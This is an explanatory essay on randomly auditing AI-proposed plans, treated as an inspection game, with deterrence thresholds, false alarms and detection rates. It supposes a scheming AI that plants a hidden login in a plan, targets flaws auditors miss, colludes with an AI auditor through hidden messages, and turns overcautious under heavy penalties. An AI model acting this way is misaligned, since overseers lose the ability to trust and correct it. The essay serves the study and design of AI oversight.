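# Random audits of approved AI plans as an inspection game

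## What is a random audit of approved plans, and what is an inspection game?

A random audit of approved plans is a safeguard for organisations that let an AI system plan their work. The system proposes plans, reviewers approve or reject them, and a small random share of the approved plans then gets a second, far more thorough review. This second review can catch a harmful plan that the first one missed. It can also deter a system with aims of its own from submitting a harmful plan, because the system cannot rule out a close review. Arms control analysts studied the same problem in the 1960s, when they asked how a few inspections could make a state comply with a treaty. Their work gave rise to the theory of inspection games, a branch of game theory.

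### From plan to audit

The proposer is the AI system that writes the plans. For example, someone asks it how to move a payments database to new servers, and it returns a list of steps with the code to run and the permissions each step needs. A critic, who may be a person or another AI system, then gives every plan an ordinary review and approves or rejects it. The organisation carries out the approved plans.

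A random draw picks a few of the approved plans for an audit, which is a deep review that uses a lot of resources. The auditor may again be a person, a team or an AI system. The critic read the database plan and found it sensible, but the auditor might run each script on an isolated machine and work out who holds which password after the move. The overseer sets the number of audits and the penalty for a proposer whose plan turns out to be bad.

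In this setting, a plan is bad only if the proposer made it to serve its own aims against the overseer's. The database plan would be bad if one of its steps quietly gave the proposer a login that nobody meant it to have. A plan that destroys customer records through an honest mistake is not bad in this sense, though it may do more damage.

Auditing every approved plan would solve the problem, but it would take too much expert time. Suppose that critics approve 1,000 plans a month and that a deep review takes an expert two working days. Auditing all of them would take 2,000 working days a month, or about a hundred full-time experts. That would be expensive, people who can judge such plans in depth are scarce in most fields, and work on each plan would have to wait for its audit. The overseer therefore uses two experts, who can audit 20 plans a month, an audit rate of 2 per cent. The overseer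 draws those 20 at random so that the proposer cannot tell in advance which plans will be audited.

### The inspection game and where it came from

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a conflict between an inspectee, who could gain by breaking a rule, and an inspector, who checks whether the inspectee follows it. The inspector has limited resources and can't check everything the inspectee does. In *Inspection Games over Time*, Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) assume that the inspectee plans any violation strategically, taking the inspector's methods into account. They say this assumption makes the model a game and distinguishes it from ordinary quality control, where no one plans the defects to escape detection.

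Avenhaus and Krieger regard the model in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum by the mathematician Melvin Dresher (1962), as probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. Dresher considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products of an assembly line under a limit on arms production, or ground tremors under a ban on nuclear tests. Ordinary sampling theory did not fit because the other side might tamper with the population being sampled. Around the same time, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection. According to Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, the test ban dominated this work until about 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty turned attention to whether a state could account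 for all its nuclear material.

Researchers later applied the model to fields unrelated to weapons. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) lists papers on tax inspection (Greenberg, 1984), the auditing of accounts (Borch, 1990) and environmental protection (Avenhaus, 1994). The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) adds insurance.

Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, give an environmental example that closely resembles the audit of AI plans. A firm has several truckloads of toxic waste. It can pay to dispose of each load legally, or try to dump one load a day in the river, which costs nothing unless the inspector catches it. The inspector has enough staff to watch the river on only some days. Each truckload is a separate temptation for the firm, as each plan is for the proposer, and the unwatched days correspond to the 980 approved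 plans a month that nobody audits.

### Why no fixed choice is stable

The simplest case of this conflict involves a single approved plan, which the proposer has made either honest or bad. The overseer either audits it or does not, and each chooses without seeing the other's choice. We assume for now that an audit exposes every bad plan and clears every honest one.

| | Honest plan | Bad plan |
|---|---|---|
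| Overseer audits | The overseer pays for a review that finds nothing. The proposer gets what honest work brings. | The overseer pays for the review and exposes the plan. The proposer suffers the penalty, its worst outcome. |
| Overseer does not audit | The overseer gets a sound plan and saves the cost, its best outcome. The proposer gets what honest work brings. | The overseer bears the harm, its worst outcome. The proposer gets what it wanted, its best outcome. |

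If the overseer never audits, the proposer does best by submitting bad plans. The overseer's best response to bad plans is to audit, and once the overseer audits every plan, the proposer does best by submitting honest ones. But an overseer who receives only honest plans spends resources on reviews that find nothing, and would rather stop. Bad plans then become the proposer's best choice again.

This cycle of responses arises only under two conditions, which Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) state in *Inspection and crime prevention* for a police force and a population of possible offenders. The benefit of inspecting a violator must exceed the cost of the inspection, or the inspector would never inspect. A violator who is inspected must also expect an overall loss, or even certain inspection would not deter him. When an overseer audits AI plans, the second condition fails if the proposer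 does not mind the penalty, and the situation is then not an inspection game.

A choice is a best response if it serves a player best given what the other player does. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others', so no player gains by changing strategy alone (Turocy and von Stengel, *Game Theory*, 2003). None of the four cells in the table is a Nash equilibrium. But John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has one if players may use mixed strategies, which means picking at random among the available choices with fixed probabilities.

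A player whose opponent randomises faces a gamble. The usual measure of a gamble's value is its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For example, an even chance of winning 2 or losing 1 has an expected value of 0.5.

Kolokoltsov and colleagues give a numerical example. An individual who complies with the law gets 0 whether or not the inspector comes. One who violates it gets 2 if the inspector stays away and loses 1 if the inspector comes. If inspections happen half the time, violation yields 0.5 on average, so it is the best response. If they happen four times in five, violation yields minus 0.4 on average, so compliance is better. The two choices are equally good on average when the inspector comes two times in three.

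The inspector's payoff is 1 for catching a violator, minus 2 for missing one, minus 1 for inspecting someone who complied and 0 for not inspecting someone who complied. If one person in ten violates, the average payoff is minus 0.8 for inspecting and minus 0.2 for not inspecting, so the inspector does not inspect. If half violate, the averages are 0 and minus 1, so the inspector inspects. If one in four violates, both choices average minus 0.5 and the inspector has no reason to prefer either.

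In the mixed equilibrium, the inspector inspects two times in three and the inspectee violates one time in four. Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs, which newcomers tend to find backwards. This is because each side randomises at exactly the rate that makes the other side's two choices equally good for it. Neither side has to randomise literally. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also read the probability of violation as the share of violators in a large population, and for the proposer it could be the share of its plans that are bad.

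These numbers do not carry over to AI plans. This inspector profits from catching a violation, as a transport company does from a fine, while an overseer would probably consider even an exposed bad plan worse than an honest one. That changes the numbers, but the circle remains as long as exposing a bad plan is better than missing it. The inspection rate is as high as two in three because the violator stands to gain twice what he risks.

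Rates nearer 2 per cent can be enough when the penalty is large relative to the gain from cheating. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) analyses ticket inspection on Munich's public transport. A passenger is indifferent between paying and dodging the fare when the fine, multiplied by the chance of inspection, equals the fare. If the fine were fifty times the fare, this would happen when 2 per cent of trips were inspected. Avenhaus reports that Munich's figures roughly satisfied his equation, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One reason he offers is that the inspections were not purely random, because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start work. A proposer that can guess which plans will be audited has the same advantage.

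Violations never stop entirely in a mixed equilibrium of this kind, because the inspector is more tempted to save the cost of inspecting as violations become rare. An inspector who commits to an inspection rate in advance can do better. Avenhaus shows how much the cost of inspecting matters with a model of arms control that leaves out both inspection costs and false alarms. In that model, the inspected state obeys the treaty as long as detection is likely enough.

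### What an audit is for

Some uses of audits have little to do with this game. For example, an overseer can stop a bad plan by auditing it before it is put to work, but only if the plan is in the sample. If ten of the month's 1,000 approved plans are bad, 20 random audits catch 0.2 of them on average, and in roughly four months out of five they catch none. An overseer who only wanted to stop bad plans would send the most dangerous-looking ones to the auditor instead of sampling at random.

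Random sampling is better suited to learning how common bad plans are, because the sample resembles the whole. But an overseer who audits 20 plans a month for a year and finds all 240 sound can conclude only, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about 1.2 per cent of approved plans are bad, so there could still be up to a dozen bad plans a month.

Deterrence can affect even the plans that nobody audits. The auditor checks only 20 of the 1,000 plans, but the proposer has to consider, when writing each one, that it might be audited. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, names both detection and deterrence as aims. Avenhaus and Krieger quote its aim of deterring the diversion of nuclear material "by the risk of early detection". Inspection games model this deterrent effect, meaning whether the inspectee violates in the first place, given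 what it expects the inspector to do. The effect is hard to observe because a year of audits without a single bad plan could mean that deterrence worked perfectly, that the proposer never had any bad plans to submit, or that the auditor missed them all.

### Schemers, and why deterrence needs one

The threat of a random audit deters a proposer only if it knows that audits happen, cares about the consequences, and changes its plans as a result. A proposer that wrecks the payments database because it misunderstands the software will do so however often plans are audited.

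The AI system that fits the model is a schemer, an AI that hides aims of its own and behaves well when it expects good behaviour to serve them. In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) uses the word more narrowly, for systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. He credits the term to the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He roughly estimated that if the standard training methods of the time produced an AI that pursued goals coherently and understood its own situation, there was a 25 per cent chance it would be a schemer in this sense. Schemers are hard to identify because they also behave well on tests designed to reveal their motives.

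The overseer can use the same trait. A schemer's good behaviour depends on what it expects to gain from it, and on Carlsmith's account it has to reason back from its long-term goal to its present conduct and keep checking for opportunities to defect. The chance of an audit directly affects that reasoning. Carlsmith suggests making real opportunities harder to distinguish from traps, and a random audit does this to some extent, since the auditor might read any approved plan.

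Other kinds of AI system can respond to penalties too, though less dependably. Carlsmith notes that a model that pursues only reward within the current training episode may also fake good behaviour to get it. An audit after the episode ends would not deter such a model. Penalties could also make bad plans rarer without any foresight by the proposer, if the overseer used each exposed plan to retrain the proposer. Kolokoltsov and colleagues study a human counterpart, a population whose members copy whoever seems to be doing better rather than calculating. However, such retraining starts only after the auditor has exposed a bad plan, and 20 audits a month would supply very few examples.

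We can analyse a particular proposer as a schemer without believing that it is one. Arms control officials have long objected that game theorists assume a state might cheat on a treaty it has ratified. Avenhaus answers that compliance is an equilibrium only if cheating would leave the state no better off, and that showing this requires working out what cheating would bring. The same calculation applies to a proposer, even one whose every plan so far has been honest.

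## How often must approved plans be audited to deter a bad one?

A random audit deters a schemer if a bad plan, given the risk of exposure, is worth less to it than honest work. The overseer therefore needs to know the lowest audit rate that meets this condition. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, ask the same question for an inspector with fixed resources and several independent inspectees, where the aim is to find the minimum level of resources that deters all violations. For one proposer and one plan, a few lines of algebra give the answer.

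### The threshold for a single plan

The proposer's payoffs are relative to honest work, which counts as zero. A bad plan brings the proposer a gain of G if nobody exposes it and a loss of L if an audit does.

A bad plan is exposed if the random draw picks it, which happens with probability q (the audit rate), and the auditor then recognises it as bad, which happens with probability d (the detection rate). The probability of exposure, s, is therefore q times d. If auditors recognise half of the bad plans they examine, the overseer's audit rate of 2 per cent gives an exposure probability of only 1 per cent.

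Suppose that the audit takes place before anyone carries out the plan, and that the overseer cancels a plan that turns out to be bad. The proposer then gets G with probability 1 − s and loses L with probability s. On average a bad plan is worth

(1 − s)G − sL.

Honest work is better when this is below zero, which means that G is smaller than s(G + L), or

s > G/(G + L).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold. Its denominator, G + L, is the difference in the proposer's payoff between getting away with a bad plan and having an audit expose it. At the threshold the proposer is indifferent, so the overseer must audit slightly more often than that. The derivation assumes that the proposer knows the audit rate, that the overseer keeps to it, and that the proposer is risk-neutral, meaning that it judges a gamble only by its expected value. A different attitude to risk would change the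 threshold.

Avenhaus reaches the same expression for arms control treaties. A state complies if the probability of detection exceeds the gain from an undetected violation divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a detected one. His rule for fare dodgers in Munich is a special case, in which the gain is the fare and the loss is the fine minus the fare.

If G = 1 and L = 19, a value assumed for now, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent. With the present 20 audits a month, a bad plan is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 19 = 0.80, so the threat of an audit removes only a fifth of its value. To raise s to 5 per cent with a detection rate of one half, the overseer has to audit 10 per cent of approved plans, or 100 a month, which takes ten experts instead of two.

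Deterring a more tempting plan takes far more audits. With G = 5, the threshold is 5/24, about 21 per cent, and the audit rate has to reach about 42 per cent. With G = 100, the threshold is 100/119, or 84 per cent, and no audit rate is high enough. Even if the overseer audited all 1,000 plans, the auditors would miss half of the bad ones, and a bad plan would still be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 19 = 40.5 on average. To deter it, the overseer would have to improve the audits, increase the loss or reduce the gain.

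By the same condition, an exposure probability of s deters gains up to sL/(1 − s). For 20 audits a month this limit is about 0.19, so the overseer who can afford only two experts deters small abuses, but any plan with a larger gain is still worthwhile for the proposer. Auditing every plan would raise the limit to 19.

Because G is measured relative to honest work, the overseer can also lower the threshold by making honest work easier. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, show this with loan applicants who can either earn a better score or fake one. In their example, earning a credential costs 0.6 and inflating the reported assets costs 0.2, so faking saves 0.4. The loan is worth 1, and an applicant caught faking ends up at minus 1, a difference of 2. Faking stops being worthwhile when the probability of detection reaches 0.4/2, or 20 per cent.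 If the credential cost only 0.4, faking would save 0.2 and a probability of 10 per cent would be enough.

A bonus for every approved plan would lower the threshold less than an equal increase in the payoff from honest work alone, because a proposer whose bad plan escapes exposure also collects the bonus. The bonus leaves G unchanged and only adds to what the proposer loses through exposure. In the example with G = 1 and L = 19, a bonus of 1 lowers the threshold from 5 to about 4.8 per cent. Raising the payoff from honest work by 0.5, without raising the payoff from a bad plan, lowers it to 2.5 per cent.

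### Audits before and after execution

Auditing a plan before execution delays it, by two working days in the example. The overseer may prefer to let every plan go ahead and audit some of them later, but then the proposer may keep what it gained from a bad plan. If the database plan gave it a hidden login that it has already used to copy the customer records, revoking the login does not delete the copies.

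When the proposer keeps its whole gain, it gets G for certain and pays the penalty with probability s. A bad plan is then worth G − sL, where L counts only what the penalty takes away. Honest work is better when

s > G/L.

A probability can't exceed 1, so this is possible only if L is larger than G. Otherwise the proposer would submit the bad plan even if it were certain to be caught, much as a company may break a rule when the fine is smaller than the profit.

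Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive this version of the threshold in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. They model two AI systems in training, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers. They assume that the solver gets an extra benefit from a misaligned answer, such as a persuasive but false one, whether or not the auditor catches it. To deter such answers, the audit probability must exceed that benefit divided by the difference between the solver's reward for an aligned answer and its reward when an audit finds a misaligned one. If the benefit is larger than the difference, even auditing every answer won't deter the solver. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that training makes a behaviour more likely, so their solver need not reason about audits as a schemer would.

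Models of fraud often avoid this difficulty by assuming that the penalty is at least as large as the gain. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026), a person who misreports receives a payment and, if audited, pays a penalty at least as large. The real penalties mentioned in the paper meet this condition. China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illicit turnover, so if the whole turnover counts as gain, detection rates of 10 to 20 per cent would deter them. Virginia makes a driver who evades a toll pay the toll and a fee of up to $100. For a $5 toll and the full fee, the detection rate needed to deter evasion is 5/105, or just under 5 per cent. An overseer of AI plans has no statute that guarantees a penalty larger than the gain.

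Many cases lie between the two extremes. Avenhaus models a facility where a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to detect any violation, while less intensive inspections during the year may detect it sooner. The violator gains more the longer the violation goes undetected, but loses a fixed amount once it is detected. If that loss is greater than a full year's gain, the final inspection alone deters violations, so inspections during the year are unnecessary.

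A hidden login may likewise become more valuable the longer the proposer holds it. If the proposer has secured a share t of its gain by the time of exposure, the condition becomes

s > G/(L + (1 − t)G).

This is the threshold for an audit before execution when t = 0, and for a gain kept in full when t = 1. The table shows both thresholds for a loss of 19 and a detection rate of one half.

| Gain (G) | Threshold, audit before execution | Audits a month | Threshold, gain kept in full | Audits a month |
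|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 100 | 5.3% | 105 |
| 5 | 21% | 417 | 26% | 526 |
| 15 | 44% | 882 | 79% | Not even 1,000 are enough |
| 100 | 84% | Not even 1,000 are enough | Above 100% | Not even 1,000 are enough |

The timing of the audit matters a great deal when the gain and loss are close, as in the row for G = 15, but hardly at all when the loss is many times the gain, because cancelling the plan then adds little to the penalty. An overseer who doubts that the penalty is large should therefore audit before execution and accept the delay.

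How soon an audit must happen depends on how quickly the proposer gains from the plan. *Timely inspection and deterrence* studies problems in which inspectors must detect illegal activity within a critical time to meet the objectives of an agreement. If a login lets the proposer copy everything it wants within an hour, an audit the next day is too late to take away any of the gain, even if the move to the new servers still has weeks left.

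### What the critics add

So far the bad plan has already been through the ordinary review. When the proposer decides whether to write such a plan, it also has to expect that the critics may reject it. Let a be the chance that they approve a bad plan, and L0 what a rejection costs the proposer. Assume that they approve every sound plan. With an audit before execution, submitting a bad plan is worth

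a[(1 − s)G − sL] − (1 − a)L0.

Setting this below zero and solving for s gives the new threshold:

s > [G − ((1 − a)/a)L0]/(G + L).

The fraction (1 − a)/a is the expected number of rejections per approval. It is 1 if critics approve half of the bad plans, and 4 if they approve one in five. The condition therefore also holds for a proposer that keeps submitting bad plans until one is approved, provided that each attempt has the same chance. Such a proposer must subtract what it loses from the rejections from its expected gain.

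If the proposer loses nothing when a plan is rejected, L0 is zero and the condition no longer depends on the critics' skill. Better critics stop more bad plans, but a stopped plan leaves the proposer as well off as honest work would have, so the prospect of rejection doesn't deter it. Only an audit after approval could deter the proposer, and once a plan is approved, the risk of an audit and the possible gain are the same whether approval was likely or rare.

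Critics still reduce harm in this case. Suppose the proposer submits 20 bad plans in a month. Critics who approve half of them let ten through, and critics who approve one in ten let two through. The proposer has the same incentive to submit the plans either way.

Rejection without a penalty may well be common in practice. A critic who finds an unnecessary permission in the database plan will probably assume the proposer made a mistake and ask for a corrected version. The proposer then submits a clean plan, having lost only a little time.

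If the proposer does lose something when a plan is rejected, the critics can replace a good part of the audits. With G = 1, L = 19, a = 0.5 and L0 = 0.5, the threshold is (1 − 0.5)/20, or 2.5 per cent, half of what it was. At a detection rate of one half, the overseer needs 50 audits a month instead of 100. If the critics let through only one bad plan in three, the proposer can expect two rejections for each approval. It loses as much from those two rejections as it gains from a plan that escapes exposure, so the threshold falls to zero and the critics deter the proposer without any audits.

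Penalising every rejection also penalises honest proposers, because critics sometimes reject sound plans. The penalty therefore deters bad plans only to the extent that critics reject them more often than sound ones. If the critics in the example with a = 0.5 also reject one sound plan in ten, and the proposer submits each plan only once, the audit rate needed for deterrence rises from 2.5 to 3 per cent. If they rejected sound plans as often as bad ones, the penalty would have no deterrent effect.

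Critics can also lower the required audit rate by limiting what a bad plan can contain. If they reliably reject any plan that asks for permission to change payment records, the proposer has to settle for a login that can only read them, which makes the plan less valuable to it. If this reduces the proposer's gain from 5 to 1, the required audit rate falls from about 42 to 10 per cent, even if rejection carries no penalty.

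### The numbers the overseer has to guess

With a detection rate of one half, 20 audits a month, or 2 per cent of approved plans, deter a bad plan only if the proposer would lose more than 99 times as much from exposure as it would gain from success. If auditors recognised every bad plan they examined, 49 times would be enough. If the loss were only 19 times the gain, the same 20 audits would still deter, provided that the proposer expected to lose more than 0.8 of the gain through rejections for each plan it got approved. An audit rate of 2 per cent can therefore be enough, but only if the proposer would lose far more from exposure than it would gain from success, or if the critics' rejections already impose a substantial loss.

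The overseer can estimate a and d by giving critics and auditors test plans with known flaws. These tests cannot measure G, L and L0, because those values describe what the proposer wants. Harm to the organisation is a poor substitute for them and does not appear in the threshold. Deleting the customer records may be catastrophic for the organisation but worth nothing to the proposer, which may place a high value on a login that does no damage for months.

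Avenhaus and Krieger point out that for the problems they study only the ratio of gain to loss matters, so the overseer need not put either on an absolute scale. But they say that in many applications such values can be estimated "only very roughly or not at all". This is one reason many of their models take the violation as given and look for the inspection plan that detects it soonest, which requires no knowledge of what the violator wants.

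The same problem arises in proposals for AI oversight. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) suggests using security games, in which a defender commits to a pattern of inspections and an attacker observes it before choosing a target. One application is auditing human feedback that attackers may have corrupted to influence an AI system's training. The paper names estimating payoffs as a key challenge even there, where the attackers are people. Payoffs are harder to estimate when the attacker is an AI system, because an overseer knows much less about what it might want.

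Near the threshold, a small error can end deterrence. Suppose the overseer believes G is 1 and audits 110 plans a month, 10 per cent more than that value requires. If G is really 1.2, a bad plan is worth about 0.09 on average, and a risk-neutral proposer will submit it. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, finds the same sudden loss of deterrence in a model of a treaty that limits nuclear tests. The inspector's best setting lies just inside the range in which the other side complies, and a small error past the edge of that range leads the other side to violate the treaty. He therefore considers it natural to leave a safety margin.

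A margin doesn't help if inspections can't change the other side's behavior. In Weissenberger's model, the inspector doesn't know whether he faces a state that he can deter, one that will violate the treaty at any available level of detection, or one that would comply without inspections. Aiming for deterrence is best only if the state is likely enough to be one he can deter.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti are more optimistic about estimation errors, but their lender deals with a large population. A single audit rate deters the applicants who would lose most if caught, and when audits are expensive it can be best for the lender to tolerate cheating by the others. The lender has to estimate what share of applicants falls below each level of loss. If those estimates are never wrong by more than 5 percentage points, the lender loses at most what it would gain by deterring another 10 per cent of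 the would-be cheats. An overseer with one proposer has no population over which errors can average out. If it overestimates what the proposer would lose if caught, it may deter none of the plans it meant to deter. The proposer can also choose which plans to corrupt, so the overseer has to set the rate for the most valuable bad plan the proposer could submit. A rate based on the average gain would be too low.

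## What if the deep review misses flaws or accuses sound plans?

The thresholds so far allow for auditors who miss bad plans, but not for auditors who condemn sound ones. Auditors make both mistakes, and a stricter auditor misses fewer bad plans but condemns more sound ones. For example, if auditors condemn every database plan that contains a permission they cannot explain, they will find more hidden logins but also condemn plans whose permissions are merely untidy.

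Avenhaus and colleagues treat inspection as an extension of a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor presumes that the plan is sound and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The auditor can raise a false alarm by rejecting a sound plan, or miss a violation by accepting a bad one. But the proposer writes the plan, the code and the explanations, so it largely decides what evidence the auditor sees.

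The auditor sets a bar for how much evidence is needed to condemn a plan. The detection rate and the false alarm rate are both zero if the bar is so high that no plan is condemned, and both 100 per cent if it is so low that every plan is. An audit is informative only if bad plans are more likely to be condemned than sound ones, which requires a bar between these extremes.

### The threshold with false alarms

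Let f be the false alarm rate, the chance that an audit condemns a sound plan. The overseer cannot tell a false alarm from a real discovery, so we assume that both cost the proposer the same loss L. Honest work is then worth −qfL instead of zero. With an audit before execution, a bad plan is still worth G − qd(G + L). Honest work is better when

q > G/(dG + (d − f)L).

Without false alarms, this is the earlier threshold. With G = 1, L = 19 and d = 0.5, a false-alarm rate of f = 0.05 raises the required audit rate from 10 to about 11 per cent, or from 100 to about 110 audits a month. The increase is small because a bad plan is ten times as likely to be condemned as a sound one. With f = 0.3, the overseer would need about 233 audits a month. If f were as high as d, no audit rate would be enough.

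Avenhaus and Krieger illustrate the trade-off between missed violations and false accusations with a test of a single normally distributed measurement. A violation raises the measurement's average by 1.5 standard deviations. For G = 1 and L = 19, their curve gives the figures below. The last column assumes that all 1,000 approved plans are sound.

| False alarm rate | Detection rate | Audits a month needed to deter | Sound plans condemned a month |
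|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 257 | 3 |
| 5% | 44% | 127 | 6 |
| 24% | 79% | 90 | 21 |
| 50% | 93% | 109 | 55 |

With the bar that needs the fewest audits, auditors condemn about a quarter of the sound plans they examine. Few organisations would accept that to save 37 audits a month. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who credibly announces the bar in advance does best with the lowest false alarm rate that still deters violations. Avenhaus and Krieger note that inspectors in practice usually choose a conventional rate, such as 1 or 5 per cent. In one of their numerical examples, violations are deterred only when the false alarm rate lies between two limits. Above the upper limit, false alarms make honest behaviour so unrewarding that violation becomes the better choice again.

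The overseer can also reduce the proposer's loss from a false alarm. Avenhaus assumes that an inspectee loses less from a false alarm than from a detected violation. If a second auditor reviews each condemned plan and clears most of the sound ones, cutting the average loss per false alarm from 19 to 2, the required audit rate falls back to 10.1 per cent. But the second auditor will also clear some bad plans, which lowers d.

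### What false alarms do to honest work

Ten extra audits a month matter much less than the effect of false alarms on sound plans. At an audit rate of 11 per cent, false alarms reduce the proposer's payoff by about 0.1 per sound plan on average, a tenth of what it would gain from an undetected bad plan. Because the proposer can instead submit nothing, or a plan that attempts less, it will not submit a sound plan that is worth less to it than that loss.

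Wrongful accusations hurt ambitious plans most, because unusual steps look suspicious. Suppose that auditors wrongly condemn 20 per cent of the plans that redesign the database's access rights, but only 1 per cent of those that copy the old rights. The proposer's expected loss is then about 0.42 for a redesign and 0.02 for a copy, so the proposer will copy the old rights even when the organisation needs new ones. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, similarly warn that if overseers punish AI agents too aggressively for colluding, the agents may become overly conservative and avoid legitimate cooperation as well. They base this warning on human institutions and do not test it.

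Retraining the proposer on condemned plans could make it overcautious even if it never calculates its chances. If ten of the 1,000 approved plans are bad, 110 audits a month expose an average of about half a bad plan and condemn between five and six sound ones. About ten of every eleven training examples would then teach the proposer to avoid something harmless. This ratio gets worse as deterrence improves, because bad plans become rarer while the false alarms continue.

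### Why auditors may miss what the critics missed

The detection rate d in the threshold applies to bad plans that critics have approved, and it may be well below the rate for bad plans in general. Suppose a proposer writes 50 crude bad plans and 50 subtle ones, and auditors would recognise 90 per cent of the crude plans and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. Over all 100 plans, d is 50 per cent. But if the critics reject 40 of the crude plans and 10 of the subtle ones, auditors would recognise only 13 of the remaining 50, so d is 26 per cent. With f = 0.05, the required audit rate rises from 11 to about 24 per cent. If the proposer submits only subtle plans, the required rate rises to 95 per cent.

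A proposer can do this only if it can tell which flaws auditors will miss. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a human expert can. One researcher carried out ten AI safety projects honestly, produced twelve sabotaged versions, and rated how easy the sabotage in each would be to find. The ratings correlated moderately with what the auditors found. No human or AI auditor identified any of the planted flaws in the two attacks the researcher expected to be hardest to catch. But two attacks is a very small sample, and human auditors were no less suspicious of these projects than of the other sabotaged ones.

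The critics' selection does less damage if auditors make different mistakes from critics, but this is hard to arrange when both are language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer more often if they share a developer or base architecture, or if they are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. An overseer who picks the two strongest models as critic and auditor may therefore get two reviewers that miss many of the same flaws. Adding more AI judges helps only in part. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that averaging over a panel reduces the errors peculiar to each judge but not those that all of them share.

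Different AI reviewers often miss different errors, though. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 of the errors, and all eleven together caught 93. Running the same model three times turned up no additional errors.

A separate auditor may be no better than a model reviewing its own work. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models judged pairs of answers in which the version written with user feedback was the better one. A small model judging its own answers chose correctly in 67.6 per cent of cases, while a much stronger outside judge did so in 80.8 per cent. When the answers came from a large model, that model and the outside judge both chose correctly only about 54 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

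An auditing team can differ from the critics in its members, in what it knows and in what it can check. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that what an AI judge is shown matters more than which judge is used. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a test with errors planted in astrophysics papers. A system that had to retrieve and read the cited papers caught 46.7 per cent of the false citations, and no other system caught more than 26.7 per cent. This advantage disappeared on machine learning papers, apparently because the models already knew the literature.

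For the database plan, the auditors would need the original request, the access records and a machine to run the scripts on. If they see only the proposer's summary and the critics' comments, they are likely to repeat the critics' mistakes. A separate team also has no earlier approval of its own to defend, but it still needs a reason to look hard when it rarely finds anything.

### When the auditor sides with the proposer

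An AI auditor may knowingly pass a bad plan, for instance if it is itself a schemer whose aims fit the proposer's. Suppose that half of the audits go to such an auditor, which passes every bad plan but condemns sound ones as often as other auditors do. The detection rate then falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and the required audit rate rises from 11 to about 25 per cent. If colluding auditors do all the audits, the audits detect no bad plans and so do not deter the proposer.

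The proposer and the auditor may be able to collude without agreeing to it beforehand. Idowu and colleagues cite simulations in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without communicating, and experiments in which language models hid messages to each other in ordinary text. A proposer that can hide messages could mark a bad plan for the auditor within the plan's own text.

They suggest adapting remedies for collusion between people. Public agencies rotate staff so that no official becomes too close to a firm, and independent monitors sit in on the evaluation of construction bids. Competition authorities grant immunity to the first cartel member to confess, which gives every member a reason to distrust the rest. An overseer could draw the auditor for each plan at random from several AI systems and people, and reward an AI auditor that reports the proposer for trying to collude.

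These remedies work less well when the parties are AI systems. Rotating auditors changes little if they are all copies of one model, and a reward does not tempt an auditor that cares more about the bad plan succeeding than about the reward. Having people repeat some of the AI audits avoids both problems, but it takes expert time that the AI auditors were meant to save.

### Measuring the detection rate

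To estimate d with test plans, someone outside the auditing team writes plans with known flaws and submits them to the critics alongside ordinary plans. The test plans that the critics approve go to auditors who do not know which plans are tests, and the overseer withdraws the test plans before anyone carries them out. The share of these plans that the auditors condemn estimates d for approved plans. The same procedure, using plans that trusted people wrote honestly, gives an estimate of f.

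Estimating d with planted plans takes up a good deal of audit time. If d is near one half, the overseer needs about 96 approved planted plans to estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. At 20 audits a month, this would take almost five months, during which no real plans would be audited. The test also cannot rule out collusion, because a colluding auditor could condemn the planted plans and pass the plans that the proposer has marked.

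Researchers have used the same method on scientific work, where reviewers search for deliberately planted flaws.

| Source | Material | Planted flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenoy and colleagues | 22 research projects with their code, 12 of them sabotaged with 33 flaws in total | Human auditors 17%, best AI auditor 32% | Human auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged and 31% of honest projects at one bar |
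| Litvak | 10 psychology papers with 100 errors | AI reviewers 30% to 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 30 astrophysics and machine learning papers with 357 errors | Best AI reviewer 71% in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning | Below 10% for most systems |

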